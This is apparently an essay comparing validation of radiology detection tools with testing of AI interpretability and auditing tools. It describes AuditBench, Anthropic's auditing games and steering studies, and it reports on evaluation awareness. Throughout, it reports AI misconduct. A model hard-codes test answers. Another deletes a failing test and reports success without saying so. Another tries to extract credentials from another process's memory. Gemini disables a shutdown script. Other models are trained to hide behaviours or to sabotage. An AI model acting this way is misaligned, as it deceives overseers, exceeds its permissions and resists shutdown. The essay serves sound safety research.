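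| | Specificity | 89.6% | 90.7% |

At Fenton's seven clinics, the fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not, because only 156 of the women screened there with CAD had cancer. In the later study, CAD did not increase false alarms or help find cancers, even when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with the software. The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists is more worrying, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so other differences between the clinics may have affected the results.

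Lehman and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the number of false marks. On the most optimistic view, CAD would let a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 wrong ones. A radiologist who has dismissed that many marks is likely to dismiss the correct one too.

A tool can also mislead its user by leaving a lesion unmarked. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with and without CAD. When the software had marked a visible mass, they found the cancer about 83% of the time with or without CAD. When it had left the mass unmarked, they found 37.4% of cancers without CAD but only 30.1% with it, apparently because they took the missing marks as reassurance. An auditor shown a page of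 harmless SAE features could be falsely reassured in the same way.

### Studies with many readers

Radiologists usually use multi-reader studies to catch such problems before a product reaches clinics. Several radiologists read the same set of cases with and without the tool, and the researchers compare each radiologist's two results. The neck phantom experiment with seven radiologists had this basic design, though it compared reconstruction programs.

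The average benefit is uncertain for two main reasons: the tool may help some readers more than others, and it may help on some cases more than others. With R readers and C cases, the variance of the estimated benefit is roughly

V(readers)/R + V(cases)/C + V(remainder)/(R × C),

where V(readers) is how much the benefit varies between readers and V(cases) how much it varies between cases. Adding cases does nothing to shrink the first term. A study with a single reader can't estimate it at all, however many cases that reader sees.

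*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a study in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been passed as negative. Thirty-one were from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings of those women's mammograms, up from 32.2% without it, and 17 of the 19 improved. But all 19 also recalled more healthy women, raising the recall rate for mammograms without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%.

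In that set, CAD led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false for each correct one. But a quarter of the cases had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If CAD changed recall rates by the same amount in ordinary screening, it would add about 69 false recalls and 0.5 correct ones per 1,000 women, or about 140 false recalls for each extra cancer detected. Fenton's team estimated 157 from routine practice. The close agreement is partly luck, since the 31 cancers were unusually hard to see, but it shows that testers can use a reader study to predict trouble if they adjust its results to a realistic proportion of healthy cases.

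### Newer AI readers in randomised trials

Newer AI systems do better, at least in some settings. In one multi-reader study cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for breast imaging, AI support raised radiologists' AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89. Sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to ordinary or AI-supported reading. In ordinary reading, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

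*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of about 80,000 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for the radiologists. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, those found between screenings. That difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse in this respect.

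MASAI tested a whole workflow in which the software also allocates the second radiologist's time, so its result doesn't show how much the AI would help a radiologist who reads everything alone. An older trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), has a similar limitation. It randomly assigned 31,057 women to compare one reader using CAD with two readers without it. The single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199. These similar totals don't establish that CAD helped, because the trial didn't include a single reader without CAD to show how many of the 198 that reader would have found alone.

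The newer results also need repeating elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial has shown increased cancer detection, and that trial tested one AI system in one country.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is the closest equivalent of a reader study for interpretability tools. Its 56 models carry 14 behaviours. Each behaviour was planted using either example conversations or documents, and the models were then trained in one of two ways not to confess to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers needed to pass the tests.

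Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, as the auditor. They told it that the target had a planted behaviour but not which one. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses, and an AI judge counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. They ran 16 audits per target with each of 13 set-ups.

The simplest set-up gave the agent only a chat interface. The other 12 each added one tool. Five were white-box: SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles, and two kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards the state the model is in when it has been made to start a confession. The other seven were black-box:

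- *Prefilling* forces the target to begin its answer with words the agent chooses.
- *User sampling* has the target write the user's message instead of the assistant's.
- *Text completion* has the target continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
- *Scaffolded* versions of these three use a second AI model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run them all and return the results.
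- *Petri*, an automated auditing program, supplies its 50 most worrying conversations with the target.

Here are the main results over all 56 models:

| Set-up | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
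| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The three scaffolded tools did best. Most of their advantage came from the models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, the tool's average success rate on the conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will tend to produce similar documents when asked to continue raw text, so part of this success probably depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

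White-box tools helped with only one of the four groups. For document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on average. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. For conversation-trained models with the same anti-confession training, the success rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. With the stronger anti-confession training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

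White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when particular laws come up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits by chat, 8 with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. However, this was one of the 12 models the researchers had used to develop their tools, and two scaffolded black-box tools each succeeded in 15 audits. No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's staff. Scaffolded user sampling helped because the model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

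### Why good evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, Haiku read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a stronger model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of output was good evidence for it. In their post introducing the benchmark, the researchers explain that tools that did well on such tests often failed to improve the audits, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The second test resembles checking whether CAD marks a cancer already known to be there, since an auditor who doesn't know the answer may miss a clue that the judge finds obvious.

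They identify three reasons for the gap. The agent sometimes made little use of a good tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often chose an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions avoided this by automating more of the work.

Some tools also distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. In half of the audits with summaries, it asked about ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. The agent found the Animal Welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 audits with Petri, compared with 60 without it. But Petri helped it find a tendency to defer to users in 41 audits instead of 17. Steering towards honesty distracted the agent in a different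 way, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

The agent's third difficulty was forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. For the model that cheats on impossible tasks, SAE features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the target was writing answers to fit the tests. The same problem occurred with Petri, a black-box tool. Its summaries explicitly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent took this for ordinary flattery.

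A stronger agent might overcome all three. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5. But these models would also be better at chatting with the target, so the advantage of having a tool could grow or shrink. In the reader-study formula, AuditBench has one reader, so it can't show how the benefit varies between auditors.

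Another approach is to make the tool's output easier to use. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model report its own learned behaviours in plain words. The adapter identified the hidden behaviours in AuditBench better than any of the white-box or black-box methods it was compared with, though none of the models used to train it resembled those in AuditBench. The auditor has little to interpret in such a report, which also makes a wrong one more persuasive. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the adapters on seven other planted behaviours. They detected some and missed others entirely, and in the cases they missed, they consistently reported behaviours the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter, which also needs the model's training data, gave some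 correct signal in every case and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

### Blind audits by people

People can be the auditors too. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, each a trigger that made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They showed people pictures that interpretability tools had generated from the classifier and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right one time in eight, and people were right less than half the time even with the best tool. The test measured what people could do with a tool's output, but a real auditor doesn't get a list of eight options.

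An auditing game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 came much closer to a real audit. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with the reward models used in training, including exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

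This is encouraging for white-box auditing, but the successful teams had access to both the weights and the training data, which the fourth team lacked, and the data may have mattered as much as the weights. The teams also audited only one target, so the result could depend on that objective. People who know the answer can't repeat the audit.

AI agents can start afresh on each run. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from Anthropic, reports that an agent replaying the game solved it in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were important to its successes, whereas white-box tools helped little on most of AuditBench. Training may partly explain the difference, because the model in the game had learned about the flaws from documents, much like the AuditBench group on which white-box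 tools helped most.

None of these tests could measure how often an auditor wrongly flags a harmless model, because every target had something planted in it. In a smaller Anthropic test that included clean models, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to investigate five models. They caught all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which made them easier to catch. With so few models, these results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% for such saboteurs and a false-positive rate of up to 78% for benign models.

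### Designing the comparison

To find out whether a tool helps, a tester should run the same audits with and without it. One group of auditors should use the tool on some models and not on others, and a second group should do the reverse, so that neither easy models nor skilled auditors favour one side. The comparison then depends on the models where the outcomes differ. Suppose the tool improves the outcome on 7 of 20 models, worsens it on 1 and leaves the other 12 unchanged. If the tool made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time, so even this result is not conclusive.

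When a test compares auditors with and without a tool, the auditor without it should have the best cheap alternative. AuditBench added each white-box tool to plain chat, and the best scaffolded black-box tool outperformed them all. A developer deciding whether to pay for activation oracles would want to know what they add when the auditor already has scaffolded text completion, but the benchmark doesn't test this combination.

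Auditors must not know what has been planted, or they will see it in ambiguous evidence. The person or model that marks their answers should not know which tool they used. Blinding is becoming harder to guarantee with AI auditors. AuditBench's 14 behaviours and the name of the fictional assistant its models play, PRISM-4, are public. An agent trained after February 2026 may have had the list in its training data. A rerun with a newer agent therefore needs new behaviours and a new name, or the agent could score well from memory.

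The test should include some models with no hidden behaviour, and auditors should know that these may be present. If auditors have ten guesses and know that every model has a hidden behaviour, they lose nothing by guessing wildly. An auditor who always included flattery, self-promotion and excessive deference in the ten guesses would correctly identify 3 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours (21%) without looking at a model. It is better to ask auditors first whether the model has a hidden behaviour, and then for their single best description of it. The tester can then count false accusations as well as misses.

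The test should also limit time and money, and the limit should cover everything the tool consumes. AuditBench limited the agent to 25,000 tokens of its own writing but did not count tool output. One call to a scaffolded tool could therefore return 100 replies from the target, while an agent with only chat had to write every question itself. Some of the scaffolded tools' advantage may come from showing the agent more of the target's behaviour. A tester could check this by having a second model write 100 ordinary chat questions at a time and giving the agent all the answers. For human auditors, the equivalent limit is hours of work, including time learning the tool and following up its false leads.

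## Confirming findings on models with nothing planted in them

When an auditor reports that a naturally trained model recognised a test, there is no known answer to check the report against. Radiologists face the same problem with every patient. They compare a scan with a reference standard, the best independent evidence of what was there, and they have to allow for errors in that evidence too.

### How radiologists check a result in a patient

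The most direct evidence is a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of the suspicious tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The needle can miss a small lesion, and pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline cases. A biopsy also carries some risk, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients whose scans look suspicious, which distorts the measured accuracy of the scan.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a scan flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors then biopsy all 170 flagged patients and one in ten of the rest: 2 of the 20 patients whose cancer the scan missed and 81 of the 810 healthy people it cleared. Among the biopsied patients, the scan found 80 of 82 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and cleared only 81 of 171 healthy people, an apparent specificity of 47%. If the doctors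 chose the one in ten at random, a statistician can correct both figures by counting each of those patients ten times. If they biopsied only flagged patients, no such correction is possible.

An audit has the same weakness when people read only the transcripts a tool has flagged. They learn how many flags were false but not how much misconduct the tool missed. To find that out, they would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, ideally without knowing which transcripts the tool had flagged.

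Checking CT against a second type of scan spares the patient a needle biopsy, but both scans can miss the same tumours. If CT and MRI both miss the smallest ones, comparing CT with MRI will make CT look more accurate than it is. The results are also harder to trust when the reference standard includes some of the images being tested, as it did in the Norwegian study of liver metastases.

Doctors can also check a finding by waiting to see whether the lesion grows. One that grows over several months is more likely to be a tumour than one that stays the same for two years. But the study may count a tumour that first appeared after the scan as a miss, and it will count the scan as a correct all-clear if a slow-growing tumour is found only after the study has ended. Treatment in the meantime can also make a real tumour disappear.

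### Substitutes for a biopsy

A tester can't confirm a finding in an AI model by taking a tissue sample, and reading the same activations again with the same tool adds no independent evidence. Several other kinds of evidence can partly confirm the finding.

The easiest check is to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. For example, Anthropic reported that decoded activations showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before reaching that word, which anyone can check by letting the model finish the line. A correct prediction shows that the readout is useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence for the tool if someone who had seen only the text would have predicted the same thing. A tool can also succeed for the wrong reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie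 detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on strategic deception. The new inputs should therefore include lies that lack the usual signs, as well as honest responses that contain them.

An intervention gives stronger evidence, because the tester changes something inside the model and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers have done this with natural language autoencoders by editing the decoded text and converting it back into activations. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this changed the model's output in specific examples.

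A change in behaviour can still be misleading. In one session, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the signing credentials. It searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from another process's memory. Anthropic replayed the session while steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Steering away from the feature reduced the searching, and the model went about the task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the searching, but the model refused the task and called it unsafe. A tester who counted only the searches would have seen much the same result from opposite interventions. The prediction should therefore specify how the behaviour will change, not just that it will become rarer.

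Some interventions need no access to the model's internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Auditors could use a result like this to check an interpretability tool, because the result doesn't depend on one.

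Training records can show where a behaviour came from. Early versions of a Claude model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. Decoded activations suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user was not a native English speaker, and researchers traced this to malformed training data. For some of Claude Mythos Preview's overeager actions, Anthropic found closely related examples in the training data by searching for key phrases and commands. But a very large dataset contains examples of almost anything, so finding some is weak evidence unless they are more common than examples of behaviours the model doesn't show. If the behaviour disappeared after retraining without those examples, that would be much better evidence, but retraining is expensive and only the developer can do it.

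Agreement between two methods is useful if they tend to make different mistakes. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbalizer described concern about a grader at about 10% of the tokens. SAE features indicated that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but none of them related to grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that its SAEs might be too small to have learned such a feature. This may be right, but if agreement counts as confirmation, disagreement should count against the finding. The instructions also mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the verbalizer's references to grading could have come from them. Anthropic did not test whether awareness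 of a grader affected what the model did.

The equivalent of medical follow-up is to wait and see whether problems come to light in other ways. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Such incidents can show that an earlier all-clear was too confident. A period without incidents is harder to interpret, because misconduct may go unnoticed. To learn about a particular tool, the developer would need someone unaware of the incident to look for warning signs in readings saved before it.

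### Inserting a lesion into a real scan

A tester can also combine a real scan with a simulated lesion. The anatomy and the noise are then real, but the tester still knows where the lesion is. von Falck, Bratanova and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of Sinogram Affirmed Iterative Reconstruction of CT Data on Image Noise*, used software that stores faint lesions taken from real CT scans and blends them into other images. In its usual form, blending calculates each pixel as

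new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × lesion value,

where α sets how strongly the lesion shows.

The software can add lesions to any CT image, including a patient's, but the researchers used scans of a uniform phantom. They inserted lesions 4 to 10 mm across and 20 HU darker than the background. A computed score measured how visibly each image differed from the same image without the lesion. By this score, an iterative program from Siemens did at least as well at half the dose as filtered back projection at the full dose.

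However, the researchers inserted the lesions into finished images, after the program had removed the noise, so the program could not have smoothed the lesions away. Adding the lesions to the scanner's raw readings before reconstruction avoids this problem. Unlike phantoms, patients may also have real lesions that nobody knows about, so an unexpected mark isn't necessarily a false alarm.

Planting a behaviour in an AI model involves a similar choice. Fine-tuning a finished model is like adding a lesion to a finished image. Integrated training, which Szablewski and colleagues used on a small open model, is like adding the lesion to the raw readings, because the altered examples go through the same process as the rest of the data.

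A developer could plant a behaviour in a copy of a commercial model by copying the model partway through training and finishing the copy on slightly altered data. It would then give auditors both versions without saying which was which. The planted behaviour should be harmless, and the developer would never release the altered copy. If a tool reported something other than the planted behaviour in both versions, it might have found a natural tendency. If it did so only in the altered copy, a side effect of the planting would be more likely. The test would measure how well the tool finds planted behaviours in a model very close to the one going on sale, but it would provide little evidence about tendencies that develop gradually over the whole of training.

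### Three findings on Claude models

Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This is good evidence that the 0% result was unreliable. The rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because the essay describes the correction as partial, or lower, because steering can disturb a model in other ways.

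Anthropic used more controls for Claude Mythos Preview. It applied the activation verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, the model had not mentioned a test. In a control set of 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed the same awareness.

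The verbalizer therefore doesn't report tests everywhere. But the audits included a darknet shop selling enriched uranium and a bank customer hinting at suicide, while the blank consisted of ordinary programming. The verbalizer might associate dramatic situations with tests. Anthropic acknowledges that false reports could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Real conversations about crime or suicide would make a better blank.

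The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without saying that it was a test. Its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Anthropic was more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged, and it presented four in which the probe's reading was among the top 5%. But if two unrelated methods flag 7.6% and 5% of turns, they will both flag about 38 turns in every 10,000 by chance, so four examples can illustrate the finding but can't confirm it.

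To test causation, researchers steered an earlier version of the model by suppressing directions associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, they used directions derived from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. It had little effect on deception, for which no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Evaluation awareness thus seems to have made this early version look somewhat better behaved in audits. The experiment doesn't show that awareness changed the outcome in the turns the verbalizer flagged, because it used other directions and an older version of the model.

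Evidence from both steering and correlation links positive emotions to destructive actions. In the steering experiments, the researchers cut off real transcripts from internal use just before an action such as deleting a colleague's files, then had an earlier version of the model continue them many times. Steering toward positive emotions made the model deliberate less before acting, while steering toward frustration, or traits such as "perfectionist", made it deliberate more and destroy less. For the correlation, they compared the moments before destructive actions with moments in similar transcripts when the model stopped to think. Having both kinds of evidence makes it less likely that the link is just a spurious correlation or a side effect of steering. The main remaining doubt is that the researchers tried many directions and highlighted the groups with reliable effects, so the result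 should be repeated on new transcripts. They offer a tentative explanation, that negative feelings make the model stop and think much as they make people ruminate.

### DeepMind's practical test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, and judged its progress mainly by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations using few features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* observes that most studies evaluated SAEs on proxy measures like this. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from DeepMind instead used SAEs to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

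They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as repeating it in capital letters, so a detector that just looked for alarming words would wrongly flag them.

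The linear probe, which uses all the activations, was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage on these prompts, because a detector using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Detectors using one SAE feature did much worse than the probe and couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

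The SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.039–0.048 on new ones. A tester using only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstructions were good enough.

SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. A question-mark feature was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected such differences before the main comparison. This presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect data problems about as well, and that adding SAEs to standard probing methods brought no consistent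 improvement.

The reason for the failure is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may not have learned the right concepts cleanly. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe on this task. So the result is better evidence about which detector to use than about whether SAE features are real.

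The team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In its December 2025 essay, it called SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but said that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. SAEs had also failed to beat simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness. Researchers haven't abandoned SAEs, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) released a new set of interpretability tools in December, and Anthropic was still using SAE features in 2026.

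### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Anatomists agree on what a liver is, physicists can calculate how strongly it absorbs X-rays, and pathologists have criteria for a metastasis. Researchers have no comparable agreement about the parts of an AI model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components, and that the methods for dividing them in other ways lack a solid theory. Smith and colleagues doubt that a true set of concepts exists inside a model. Two auditors who disagree about a "concealment" feature therefore have no shared criteria to consult.

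Researchers also seldom define what they want from an explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining AI models and found formal definitions of the goal in only 11%. They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. The group was small and mostly used older methods that score the importance of inputs, so the figure may not apply to safety auditors.

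Even with agreed definitions, several explanations can fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two causes. One is underspecification, where the data don't distinguish between the explanations. In DeepMind's uncorrected data, a detector could have separated many of the prompts by whether they were harmful or by whether they contained question marks. New data with harmful questions would show which of the two it used. Testers can also limit how complicated an explanation may be.

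The other cause is overdetermination, where the model has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose that components A and B both detect dangerous requests, and the model refuses if either one does. Disabling just one of them changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. But if only one is left working, the model still refuses, so each also looks like the whole mechanism. The tester has to disable both to discover the backup. With 30 components there are more than a billion possible combinations, too many to try them all. Collecting more ordinary prompts wouldn't help either, so testers need better-targeted interventions.

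Plain-language explanations have this problem too. Natural language autoencoders start their training from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B that replaced these guesses with implausible statements. The finished autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the text is true. Autoencoders for larger models might be more robust, but their developers would have to test this.

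Models also change much faster than human anatomy. A study of liver scans can take years and still apply to the next patient. Anthropic published a system card for two new models in June 2026, two months after the one for Claude Mythos Preview, and published more cards in July and September. A finding may not even hold throughout the training of a single model. Anthropic reports that the effects of steering with individual features often changed during the later stages of Claude Mythos Preview's training.

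Unlike a tumour, which doesn't become harder to see because radiologists have studied it, a model can change in response to the audit. A developer that trains a model until its readouts look harmless may teach it only to produce harmless-looking readouts. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that this would make decoded activations less useful for auditing. It could also happen less directly, if a developer tried several training methods and kept the one with the best audit results. A tool that wasn't used to train the model or choose the training method would provide a more independent check.

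Testers have one large advantage over doctors because they can copy a model and replay the same conversation a thousand times, changing one activation. A doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state to try a different treatment.

### Narrow claims

These problems are most serious for claims to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Weaker evidence can support narrower claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence they have. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

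| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have produced a refusal in one failed case | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

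*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a stated set of questions. Two different explanations can then both be useful if they lead to the same answers to the questions that matter for the decision.

A study can also limit its claim to a comparison with named alternatives. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different computations in a model draw on one shared internal state or keep separate ones. They defined four possible arrangements and built 16 small networks, four of each kind, of which their method identified 14 correctly. It wrongly reported a shared state in one of the 12 networks without one, a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, above their limit of 5%. In two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a shared state fitted better than the three alternatives.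 Blocking the paths predicted by the shared-state explanation removed about 75% of the effect under study, compared with 15% for similar paths elsewhere. Ma and colleagues claim only that a shared state is the best of the four explanations for the operations they tested, so an arrangement they did not consider might fit better.

The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview can support a similarly limited claim, that suppressing certain directions made an early version somewhat more willing to help with misuse in simulated audits. A developer could therefore reasonably treat the model's misuse scores as a little too favourable without determining what the model believed about its situation.

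## Setting the stages, pass marks and repeat checks

No single test of an interpretability tool supports more than a narrow claim, so a developer needs several tests and an order in which to run them. Medicine has had such an order for decades. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, divided the evidence for a type of scan into six levels:

1. the technical quality of the images
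2. how accurately readers diagnose from them
3. whether the result changes the doctor's thinking
4. whether it changes the treatment plan
5. whether patients do better
6. whether the benefit to society justifies the cost

They call success at each level "necessary, but not sufficient" for success at the levels above it. GE's deep learning program passed at level 1 but fell short at level 2 when radiologists looked for small lesions at low doses. Computer-aided detection marked many overlooked cancers but didn't help radiologists find more of them in routine use.

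Passing a lower level is necessary only if that level measures the right thing. A tester who required good reconstruction first would have rejected Matryoshka SAEs, which in some tests recovered the true features best even though they reconstructed activations poorly.

Few products have to pass all six levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 100 commercial products, argues that the level required depends on the intended use. For software that takes over a measurement from a radiologist, accuracy may be enough, and further trials may only raise the price. In a follow-up of the same name, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) sorted the published studies of 173 products into three groups: accuracy, effects on doctors and patients, and effects on society.

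### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts simulation as evidence in medical device submissions, but it too asks for more support when the decision depends more on the simulation or when a wrong decision could do more harm (*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, 2023). A simulation that only helps to choose the settings for a clinical trial needs less support than one that replaces part of the trial.

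Phantom measurements provide much of the evidence when a maker changes how a scanner forms its images, usually alongside some patient images that radiologists have reviewed. The agency asks for more patient data when laboratory tests can't settle whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. For software that marks suspicious areas, its 2022 guidance recommends testing the software alone on patient images and generally also testing radiologists with and without it. A phantom can't replace that second test, because the benefit depends on what the radiologist does with the marks.

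### Phantoms as a routine check

Once a scanner is in use, technicians image the same phantom every day or every week to check whether the machine has changed. The American College of Radiology's classic mammography phantom contains six fibres, five groups of specks and five lumps that imitate tumours. An image passes if at least four fibres, three speck groups and three lumps are visible. An engineer should also look at a machine whose results are getting worse, even if it still passes, such as one that showed five lumps last month and shows three today.

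The clinic can set limits for a numerical reading from the machine's past readings. Suppose a CT scanner's daily reading for water averages 0 HU with a standard deviation of 1 HU, and the technician investigates any reading more than 3 HU from zero. Random variation will then cause about one false alarm a year. If the scanner drifts by 4 HU, each day's reading has an 84% chance of falling outside the limits.

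These checks are useful because other studies have already established what the scanner can do for patients. A clinic's weekly phantom scan can't show whether mammography detects cancer early enough to help patients.

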